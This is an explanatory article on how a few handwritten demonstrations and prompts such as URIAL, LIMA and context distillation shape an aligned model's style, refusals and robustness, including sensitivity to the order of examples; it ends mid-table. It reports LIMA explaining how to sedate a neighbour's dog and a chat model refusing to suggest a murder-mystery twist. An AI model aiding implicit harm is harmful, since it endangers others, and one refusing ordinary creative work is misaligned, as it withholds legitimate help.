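# How Much a Few Handwritten Examples Determine an Aligned Model's Behaviour

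## What are handwritten examples, and how do they shape a model?

A handwritten example, usually called a demonstration, is a sample request paired with the answer that a person wants the model to imitate. Developers write demonstrations to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The standard method uses tens of thousands of human answers and judgments. Some methods use far fewer, such as three sample answers or fourteen invented conversations. The seed set is the small body of human writing from which such a method develops a model's behaviour or its training data.

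### From continuing text to answering questions

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, the model learns to make these predictions from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. A model with only this training is a base model, which Lambert (2026) calls a "glorified autocomplete" in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

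Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two continuations of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and then stops, so its output reads like a reply and Llama's does not. Tülu is a trained assistant, meaning a model given further training on example answers, and usually on people's preferences, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

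Base models have more trouble with a bare question. According to Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, they tend to repeat the question, add more questions, supply background, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well produce more phrases of the same sort. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, found that GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that did not stop at a sensible point. The models are still predicting text as they were trained to. Questions on the web often appear in lists, on an exam paper or a help page, so another question is a good prediction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, note that predicting the next token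 on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

A base model's output therefore depends heavily on the form of the prompt. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), about 90% of the probability fell on usable answers when the prompt broke off inside a structured pattern that the answer would complete. The share dropped below 10% when the prompt had a loose, unstructured ending. Base models also differ from one another. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Llama-3 base models often looped or echoed the prompt, while Qwen3 base models already produced ordered, informative lists. Handwritten examples may therefore add less to a recent base model.

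A base model usually becomes an assistant through two kinds of additional training, fine-tuning on example answers and preference training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. For InstructGPT, an early trained assistant, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, collected written answers for some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. For preference training, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to give the preferred ones higher scores. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to shift the assistant towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to that of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Lambert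 estimates that instruction data grew from roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT to a million for Tülu 3 two years later. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answer.

### One demonstration, two routes

Lin and colleagues wrote three demonstrations for use with base models. In one, the request is "What is the best way to torture a friend who stole my money?" The answer, about eighty words long, begins "Hi! I'm sorry to hear that. However, I cannot assist with that request." It continues with suggestions that a person who feels angry or hurt seek guidance or talk to someone they trust, and that a person who suspects a crime report it to the authorities rather than settle the matter alone. It also includes a warning, starting with "Remember", that violence solves nothing and can have serious consequences for both sides, and it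 ends with "I hope it helps!"

This demonstration can go in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it produces anything. Lin and colleagues put it there with the two others and a short description of how the assistant should behave, 671 words in total, and added each new question in the same layout. The base model then continues a document in which every question so far has had a courteous and complete answer, so the most likely continuation is another such answer. In this process, called in-context learning, the demonstrations change the model's output but not its weights. Using only in-context learning to make a base model act as a helpful and safe assistant is called in-context alignment. Whatever the model gains from its prompt disappears when the context resets, as Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*.

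The other way a handwritten example can shape a model is through training, either directly or indirectly. In the direct form, a developer fine-tunes the model on the demonstration, which makes the written answer more probable after the question about the friend, and similar answers more probable after similar questions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,000 examples in *LIMA*. Thirteen of these paired a toxic or malevolent request with an answer, written by the researchers themselves, that refuses in part or in full and explains why.

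A demonstration can shape a model indirectly, by serving as a pattern for generated training data. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, placed five demonstrations in a base model's prompt, gave it a stream of new requests, collected its answers, and fine-tuned the same base model on those answers with the demonstrations removed. The handwritten text therefore affects the weights only through the answers it shaped. In one of the five, the user asks who is president of the US in 2025, and the answer says the assistant's knowledge ends in September 2021. A model could repeat that date, which somebody had to choose, in any number of generated answers, all of which then become training data.

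A prompt places the model partway through a particular document, while fine-tuning changes what it predicts documents in general will look like. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a toy example. When the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not predict 64 at the start of a fresh text, though it becomes very confident about counting once a sequence is under way.

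Context distillation is the bridge between the routes. It means fine-tuning a model to behave without a prompt as it did with that prompt. Askell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it for a prompt of fourteen conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Write C for the prompt, X for some other text, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model in training. The training minimises

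L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they match. The researchers put the fourteen conversations in front of many passages, half of them ordinary pre-training text and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They recorded the 50 most probable next tokens at each position, along with their probabilities. Then they trained models to give the same probabilities when shown only the passages.

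The copy is close but not exact. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. A newer variant, from Ye and colleagues, can do better than the prompt it replaces. The model in training writes its own answers without the prompt, and a model with the prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token. Written instructions in the prompt raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on medical questions from 59.4% to 66.4%; after distillation, it reached 76.3% without the prompt. But *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that restoring the original context after this kind of distillation lowered accuracy in most of the settings tested, and sometimes overturned answers that were right without it. Results about demonstrations in a prompt therefore may not hold for training on them.

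### Demonstrations, seed tasks and principles

A seed set may contain seed tasks as well as demonstrations. A seed task is a request used to generate more requests. The model is given a few in its prompt and writes similar ones. Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, wrote 175 seed tasks. Each also came with a worked example, so the line between seed tasks and demonstrations is not sharp. Seed tasks mainly affect which subjects the training data covers, while demonstrations mainly affect how the answers are written.

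A principle is a written rule about how the model should behave, not a demonstration of that behaviour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used about ten principles on harmlessness. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and later judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. The rewritten answers and the judgements both became training material. Even with this method, people also supplied a small number of examples in the prompts.

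Principles apply to more cases than demonstrations do, but they leave more to interpretation. *SIGMA* (2026), which concerns aligning a model from a written specification, includes two principles about clarifying questions. One has the model ask when a request is ambiguous in a way that would materially change the work, and the other forbids such questions about simple or already specified tasks. Each is clear enough alone, but many real requests fall between them, and the outcome then depends on a demonstration or on how the model's earlier training leads it to interpret the principles. Sun and colleagues combine principles with demonstrations. Their demonstration about 2025 includes a passage of "internal thoughts" between the question and the answer, which names helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge as the principles that apply. Their seed tasks, principles and demonstrations together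 come to fewer than 300 lines.

### Three meanings of "fix"

The claim that a few examples fix a model's behaviour could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different. The answer about the thieving friend can serve as an example again.

A handwritten example has a style, which includes the greeting, the apology and the hopeful last line. A model that picks up this style may have changed only its manner, so it could greet the user warmly and then explain how to torture someone.

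The answer also shows conduct, meaning what the model will and will not do, by declining to help with torture. The important question is where the model draws the line in cases that no example covers, such as a request for help with blackmail, or a novelist's request for help with a crime scene. A model can refuse too little or too much. Lin and colleagues show an example of the latter, in which a trained assistant, Llama-2-70b-chat, refuses to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

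An example durably determines a model's behaviour only if that behaviour persists in new situations and after later training. A model may refuse a request in testing but comply when the request is in another language, disguised, or made at the end of a long conversation. It may also stop refusing after another developer fine-tunes it on unrelated data.

Readers' ratings of clarity and warmth measure style. They are weak evidence of conduct and no evidence of durability, although the three are related. The fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues used show good manners but no refusal of a dangerous request. Models with these conversations in the prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed.

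### Why the details might matter, and why they might not

The people who wrote the early seed sets have been open about how casually they worked. Two of the researchers on the Askell paper wrote the conversations "in an ad hoc manner", before they had built any test to measure the results. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and added that because so few bits of information are involved, those bits deserve careful study. If a few pages of text shape all of a model's later behaviour, then small accidents in those pages (a date, a favourite closing phrase, an overlooked kind of refusal) may affect a vast number of answers. How far do the pages determine what the model does, and how different would it be if the writers had chosen, ordered or worded their examples differently?

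On the opposing view, different examples would not make the model very different, because examples only select behaviour it already has. Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly says that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, and that it took less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents the current form of the idea, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Many different sets of decent examples would presumably select much the same character.

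Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong about present-day models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Anthropic is unsure whether the persona account will stay accurate as post-training grows longer and more intensive. These doubts concern heavy training. Lambert accepts that light training mostly draws out what is already in the model, and training on a handful of examples is very light.

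The selection view may well be right about small seed sets. But if a base model can produce many characters, good and bad, training on a small seed set can select a bad one. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give each training example's answer to its request. By this test, swapping the order of two examples should change almost nothing, since the same helpful character could have written both. A single careless or contemptuous answer could change a good deal, because a different sort of character would have written it.

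## How close can a few examples bring a base model to a trained assistant?

The fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 total about 4,600 words. The researchers used them as a prompt for seven base models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). To measure the effect, they wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a few other matters. Each item pairs a request with two answers, and a model passes if the request raises the probability of the better answer more than that of the worse one. The prompt improved the scores, including those for harmlessness, even though it contained no refusals.

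Bigger models benefited more from the prompt, as the researchers expected, since bigger models are better at in-context learning. In a separate test, the models continued 1,000 passages, half of them toxic, and a program scored the continuations for toxicity. Without the prompt, toxicity rose with model size. The prompt lowered toxicity, and after toxic passages the reduction was greatest in the largest models. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, and made the two largest somewhat better. Context distillation lowered toxicity about as much as the prompt did and worked about as well on many, but not all, of the other tests.

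But choosing between two ready-made answers is easier than writing one. The models did best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues thought ironic because the same models made things up in conversation.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that alignment teaches a model little beyond a format, in which case a small set of examples should suffice. They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, and called the result LIMA. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves, in a uniform tone, and took the last 50 examples from a collection of language tasks.

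On 300 test requests, people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. LIMA was less consistent in its conduct than in its style. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine and explained how to give it. The thirteen refusals in its training set had evidently not taught it to recognise implicit bad intent.

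LIMA's training set is also larger than "1,000 examples" suggests, at about 750,000 tokens, the length of several novels. LIMA's success is indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because it does not show what the training changed.

### Counting the tokens that training changes

To look for the change directly, Lin and colleagues gave a trained assistant a question and recorded its answer, taking the most probable token at every step. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the assistant's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. At marginal positions, the base model might well have produced the same token.

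Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In one sample answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length all fell at unshifted positions, so the base model already had the facts. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set an answer's style, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". They were most common near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues found similar results in three pairs of base model and trained assistant, and took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

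These percentages measure how often the base model would choose the assistant's next token when given the assistant's answer so far, including tokens the base model would not have chosen. The base model never had to write an answer by itself, so the percentages can overstate how similar its own answers would be. In an answer of 100 tokens, a figure of 77.7% leaves about 22 places where the base model would have chosen a different token, and on its own it would have diverged from the assistant's answer at the first of them. The percentages also give every token equal weight, although a single token can determine the rest of the answer. After "I", the choice between "can" and "cannot" may decide whether someone who wants to hurt a friend gets help.

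Later experiments on mathematical reasoning support this. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compared base models with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. The base model gave almost the same probabilities as the trained model at more than 83% of positions for one trained model, and more than 98% for another. The team then replaced a small fraction of a base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote. Accuracy rose towards the trained model's level as the replacements increased. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's output lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

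*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that nearly all the tokens such training promotes were already among the base model's top five choices, at points where the base model was uncertain. So training can determine whether an answer is right by changing very few tokens, nearly all of them to options the base model already ranked highly. The percentages may not carry over to assistants. The Qwen team found that fine-tuning on example answers changes many more positions than reinforcement learning does.

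### Three demonstrations and a system prompt

If a base model has the knowledge and lacks only the manner, a prompt might supply the manner. Lin and colleagues called their prompt URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It begins with a system prompt, a set of general instructions that describes the assistant and allows it to refuse controversial requests. Besides the question about torturing a friend, there are demonstrations about renewable energy and about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answers mostly restate the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where it suits, and give a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long, less than a seven-hundredth of LIMA's training set. It stays the same for every request, so a computer can process it once and store the result.

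Lin and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 requests from existing collections, 200 of them harmful. GPT-4 rated the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the harmful ones for safety. With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 across all six ratings, against 4.44 for the trained version released by its developer. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for its trained version. Llama-2-7B, a weaker base model, scored slightly lower with URIAL than its trained version did, 4.33 against 4.47.

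The effect on safety was the largest. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with only a plain template marking where the question ended and the answer began, and 4.96 with URIAL. It still scored 4.88 when the only demonstration was the one about renewable energy, so the model did not need to see an example of a refusal in order to refuse. Askell and colleagues had found something similar with their fourteen conversations. However, URIAL's system prompt mentions refusing, which may account for much of the effect.

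Lin and colleagues also tried eight demonstrations, adding one each on mathematics, coding, poetry, giving instructions for a procedure, and safety. On Llama-2-7B, safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but every other score fell, including helpfulness, from 4.22 to 4.08, and depth, from 3.88 to 3.68. Mistral-7B's safety score had little room to improve, rising from 4.92 to 5.00, and its average score barely changed. The researchers recommended three demonstrations because they take less compute and give more balanced results. They also reported that a different set of three did just as well on Mistral-7B.

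### A test with follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models and on an established test, MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives some of their results. Each cell lists the base model with URIAL first and the trained version second.

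| Base model | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

On the first answer, URIAL still scores higher than the trained version for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, the models on which Lin and colleagues had their best results. It scores clearly lower for the other three. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters suggest why. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-answer score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the trained version's score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. The three demonstrations achieved about as much as before, but the developer's own training achieved much more.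 The original result therefore depended partly on the trained assistants of 2023 being easier to match.

Follow-up questions account for most of the remaining gap, about four fifths of it for GPT-4-Base. Lin and colleagues had said, based on a case study, that URIAL could handle longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prompt did badly because all of its demonstrations stop after one answer, so they had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to each. This raised the follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 5.55 to 5.68 on Mistral-7B-v0.2, which also scored 5.68 with no demonstrations. Adding three two-turn demonstrations to the original prompt, under a separate heading, raised the scores to 6.71 for Llama and 6.31 for Mistral, compared with 7.73 and 7.21 for the trained versions.

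LIMA had a similar weakness, and a few examples did more to fix it. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the 1,000 single-answer examples and fine-tuned again, LIMA's failures in live conversation dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

### How much of the gain comes from the demonstrations?

Some of URIAL's apparent success comes from its decoding settings rather than its demonstrations. These settings control how the software running a language model picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a mild penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 for its first answers on MT-Bench with these settings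 and no demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Much of the apparent in-context alignment on this model thus came from decoding settings that stopped the software from picking bad tokens. The trained version did about equally well under all of them, so one benefit of training is robustness to poorly chosen settings. But MT-Bench doesn't test refusals, and Llama-2-70B's safety score of 1.50 without demonstrations was also measured at a temperature of 0. Good settings can get a base model to answer a question properly, but there is no evidence here that they can get it to refuse one.

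More demonstrations help only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues drew them at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 high-quality examples generated by a strong model. First-answer scores rose as the number went from 3 to 10 to 20, then levelled off, with no clear benefit beyond 30. On Llama-3.1-8B they declined slightly past 100. Adding one demonstration, the best of 100 candidates, raised scores as much as all the random ones together. Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.95 to 7.61 with that one and to 7.81 with two more, still short of the trained version's 8.27.

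### Newer models and model judges

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated the original test on base models from 2024, using Lin and colleagues' requests and demonstrations. With safety left out of the average, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.85 with URIAL, and its trained version scored 4.62. For EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, the scores were 4.27 and 4.29. The researchers suggest that preference training may explain why the gap was larger for Llama, since the trained Llama had it and the trained EuroLLM did not. This fits the earlier results fairly well. URIAL beat the trained Mistral-7B, which had been fine-tuned only on example answers, by a wide margin. But it also narrowly beat the trained Llama-2-70B, which did have preference training.

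In English, URIAL raised the safety scores of both of these base models from around 2 to 4.79 and 4.98, close to those of their trained versions. But Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, reached only 3.51 with URIAL, and the larger Llama's safety score dropped by 1.24 points when Ponce and Etchegoyhen translated the test and the demonstrations into Spanish. *RIDE* (2025), which builds its demonstrations according to stated principles, reports a base model ahead of its trained version on three sets of requests, but the base model is again Mistral-7B-v0.1.

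All of these base models are at least two years old, and tests on newer ones will be harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out that recent base models were trained on the output of other language models. A base model trained on many assistant answers may need very little prompting to write like an assistant. This would make it harder to say how much the three demonstrations contributed, though a defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could reasonably reply that such training is still pre-training.

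URIAL's scores also come from model judges. Lin and colleagues checked their judge against people's choices between pairs of answers and found good agreement (87.8%). But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, acting as judge on mathematics questions, more often picked the answers of a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples than those of one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems, even though many of the LIMA-trained model's answers were wrong. URIAL's demonstrations teach a friendly, orderly style that might sway such a judge. Any such bias should favour trained assistants too, so it probably inflates both scores more than it distorts the comparison between them.

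### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

URIAL uses three demonstrations, while the developer's trained version learned from an enormous amount of data. Zhao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, between putting SkillMix examples in the base model's prompt and fine-tuning it on the same number of them.

For first answers, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost identically on Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to about 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best result. Askell and colleagues also found that prompting could beat fine-tuning when there were very few examples. Perhaps more surprisingly, fine-tuning worked with as few as three examples, even though a model trained repeatedly on three texts might be expected to memorise them and get worse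 at everything else.

On follow-up questions, by contrast, fine-tuning did better than prompting on both models and kept improving with more examples, even though every example ended after one answer. Adding more of these examples to the prompt lowered the follow-up scores until they fell below those of the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues think that the prompted model overfits to the style of the examples. A long run of separate questions and answers is good evidence that the next question will also be separate. A fine-tuned model has no such run in its context, so it is freer to treat a follow-up as part of the same conversation.

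### Measuring superficiality in bits

The superficial alignment hypothesis has been hard to test because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. Let T be a task, δ a target score, θ the weights of a pre-trained model, and P a computer program that can use the model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

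C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without a model need only a short one with it. Such a program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a file of adjusted weights, so the definition puts all three on one scale.

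Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python scripts that loaded a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights, and measured the total size of the script and the data it loaded. They used SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, all base models from 2025. On their own, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems on a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. The script itself takes up well over half of the program's size.

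Another of their tasks is closer to what an assistant does, with requests that include rules software can check, such as a ban on commas. The models reached their best scores on this task only with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, around 1.25 megabytes. Overall, prompts made the shortest programs and gave modest gains, fine-tuning on a subset of examples worked best at medium lengths, and the longest programs stored new weights. That ordering agrees with MT-Bench, where prompting also brought a base model part of the way to a trained assistant but no further. Once a model had been through its developer's full training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, perhaps partly because that training had included data for both tasks.

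Lambert and *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* object that scores often keep rising as training continues well past a small set of examples. A second objection concerns reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that reasoning tasks depend on deeper knowledge than a superficial adjustment can supply, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also doubts that reasoning is as superficial as the earlier token tests implied. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that rising scores don't refute the hypothesis, because a high score may require few bits even if the highest possible score requires very many. They add that *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* allowed changes only to a model's output layer, and that this produces neither short programs nor good results.

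These replies are fair, but they make superficiality a matter of degree, and the researchers decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the hypothesis to hold. The tasks also don't involve refusals, so the researchers haven't measured how many bits of program safe behaviour requires.

The choice of examples could still matter, even though the numbers are low. If half a kilobyte is enough to take a model from failing most school mathematics problems to solving most of them, a different half kilobyte might lead to different behaviour. We can't tell from the length of one short program how many other short programs lead to worse behaviour.

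## How much do the choice and order of examples matter, and are newer models steadier?

In 2021 Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (a different Zhao from the one who retested URIAL) showed that GPT-3's accuracy on a task could change by tens of percentage points when only the order of the demonstrations changed. A year later Lu and colleagues found that, on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, the same demonstrations could bring a model close to the best published results or leave it little better than guessing, depending on their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, recount both results and add that most later research still assumed that the choice of demonstrations mattered much more than their order.

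The early results come from old models and tasks with short, easily checked answers. They may overstate how much order matters for a recent model, and they don't show how much it matters for an assistant's behaviour.

### Separating order from choice

The effects of choice and order are easy to confuse, because changing the demonstrations usually changes their order too. To separate them, Li and colleagues drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task, put each set in ten orders, and measured a model's accuracy on the same 500 test questions for all hundred combinations. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set alphabetically (and by label, for classification tasks) before applying the same ten shuffles. Each prompt contained between 8 and 28 demonstrations.

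Write a_ij for the accuracy with set i in order j, where there are M sets and P orders. Order sensitivity is how much results vary when the same demonstrations are rearranged:

order sensitivity = (1/M) Σ_i std(a_i1, …, a_iP)

Selection sensitivity is how much results vary when different demonstrations are used in the same arrangement:

selection sensitivity = (1/P) Σ_j std(a_1j, …, a_Mj)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how far numbers typically lie from their average. The ratio r is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity, so the choice of demonstrations matters more than their order when r is above 1.

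An invented table of accuracies, with three sets and three orders, makes the calculation concrete.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Set B | 74 | 72 | 70 |
| Set C | 71 | 74 | 68 |

For three evenly spaced numbers, the standard deviation (dividing by n − 1) equals the gap between neighbours. The rows have standard deviations of 2, 2 and 3, and order sensitivity is their average, about 2.3 points. The columns have standard deviations of 3, 2 and 2, so selection sensitivity is also about 2.3 points, and r is 1.

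In this table, order 3 is the best order for set A and the worst for the other two sets. Averaged over the sets, the three orders score 71, 72 and 70, so no order is much better in general. Averaged over the orders, the sets are similarly close, at 70, 72 and 71. A ratio of 1 can therefore arise when neither order nor choice has much effect of its own and accuracy depends on the particular combination of the two.

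### About two points on average, sometimes far more

Li and colleagues ran the grid on fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI. They prepared eight datasets and report sensitivities for seven. Sensitivity averaged 1.97 points for order and 2.25 points for selection, 14% more. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders lie about three standard deviations apart, so a developer who picks an order at random could easily end up several points below the best one.

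The gap between selection sensitivity and order sensitivity depended on the kind of task. Selection sensitivity was only 9% greater on five classification datasets, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers, but 46% greater on two sets of mathematics problems, where it writes out a solution. An assistant also writes out its answers, so the choice of examples may well matter more than their order there too, though solving mathematics problems is only loosely similar to giving advice or refusing a request.

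Li and colleagues conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection, but their grid doesn't quite establish this, because any change to a prompt would cause some of the variation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a model's answer went from right to wrong when "Answers" in the prompt became "ANSWERS". Such accidental switches add the same amount to the variance between orders as to the variance between sets, which pushes their ratio towards 1. The grid has no control with trivial edits to the prompt, which would show how much of the two points remains without these switches.

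An average of two points also includes some very large effects. Llama 3.1 8B had an order sensitivity of about 1 point on four of the seven datasets. On DBPedia, where it sorted encyclopedia entries into fourteen categories, its order sensitivity was 8.8 points and its selection sensitivity was 13.2. Its average accuracy there was 32.6%, which rose to 63.7% with an order found by searching. Swings as large as those of 2021 therefore still happen in particular pairings of model and task, and a developer could not have predicted this one from Llama 3.1 8B's results on the other datasets.

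### Good orders do not transfer

A developer might want to find a good order and keep it, but trying every order is impractical, since eight demonstrations have 40,320 orders and 28 have more than 10²⁹. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders, scored each on separate practice questions, and kept the best. They report that on generation tasks this reaches more than 95% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, though an average order already comes close to that. Across the eleven models they tested on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the average order scored 42.6%, the chosen order 44.3%, and the best order in hindsight 46.4%. The search captured less than half of the possible gain, and the remaining gap was probably due to luck on the test questions.

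Li and colleagues then tried the best order for GSM8K on MATH, a harder collection of mathematics problems, and the best order for MATH on GSM8K. Neither did better than an average order. Averaged over nine models, GSM8K accuracy was 43.9% with its own best order, 40.0% with an average order, and 40.0% with the best order for MATH. MATH accuracy was 18.8% with its own best order, 14.8% with an average order, and 14.5% with the best order for GSM8K. Both collections contain mathematics problems in English, and both were tested with eight demonstrations, so a good order seems unlikely to carry over between less similar tasks.

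A more thorough search finds larger gains. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, give every demonstration a score θ and build an order one place at a time, with higher-scoring demonstrations more likely to come early. The probability of an order π is

Pr(π | θ) = ∏_r exp(θ_π(r)) / Σ_{j ∈ R(r)} exp(θ_j)

where π(r) is the demonstration in place r and R(r) is the group of demonstrations that still have no place when r is filled. The method draws a batch of orders from this distribution, tests them on training questions, adjusts the scores so that the best orders become more probable, and repeats. With eight demonstrations, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five classification tasks from 72.6% to 75.8%. More than half of that gain came from a single task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.6%. On film reviews, which the model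 already classified correctly 91.1% of the time, the search added less than half a point.

These searches all need a single task and a set of questions with known answers. An assistant gets requests of every kind, and most have no single right answer. An order tuned on coding questions may not help with requests about medicine, and there is no reason to expect it to help with refusals.

### Do larger models vary less?

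Within most model families in Li and colleagues' grid, the larger models were steadier. The table gives some of the results, in points of accuracy.

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
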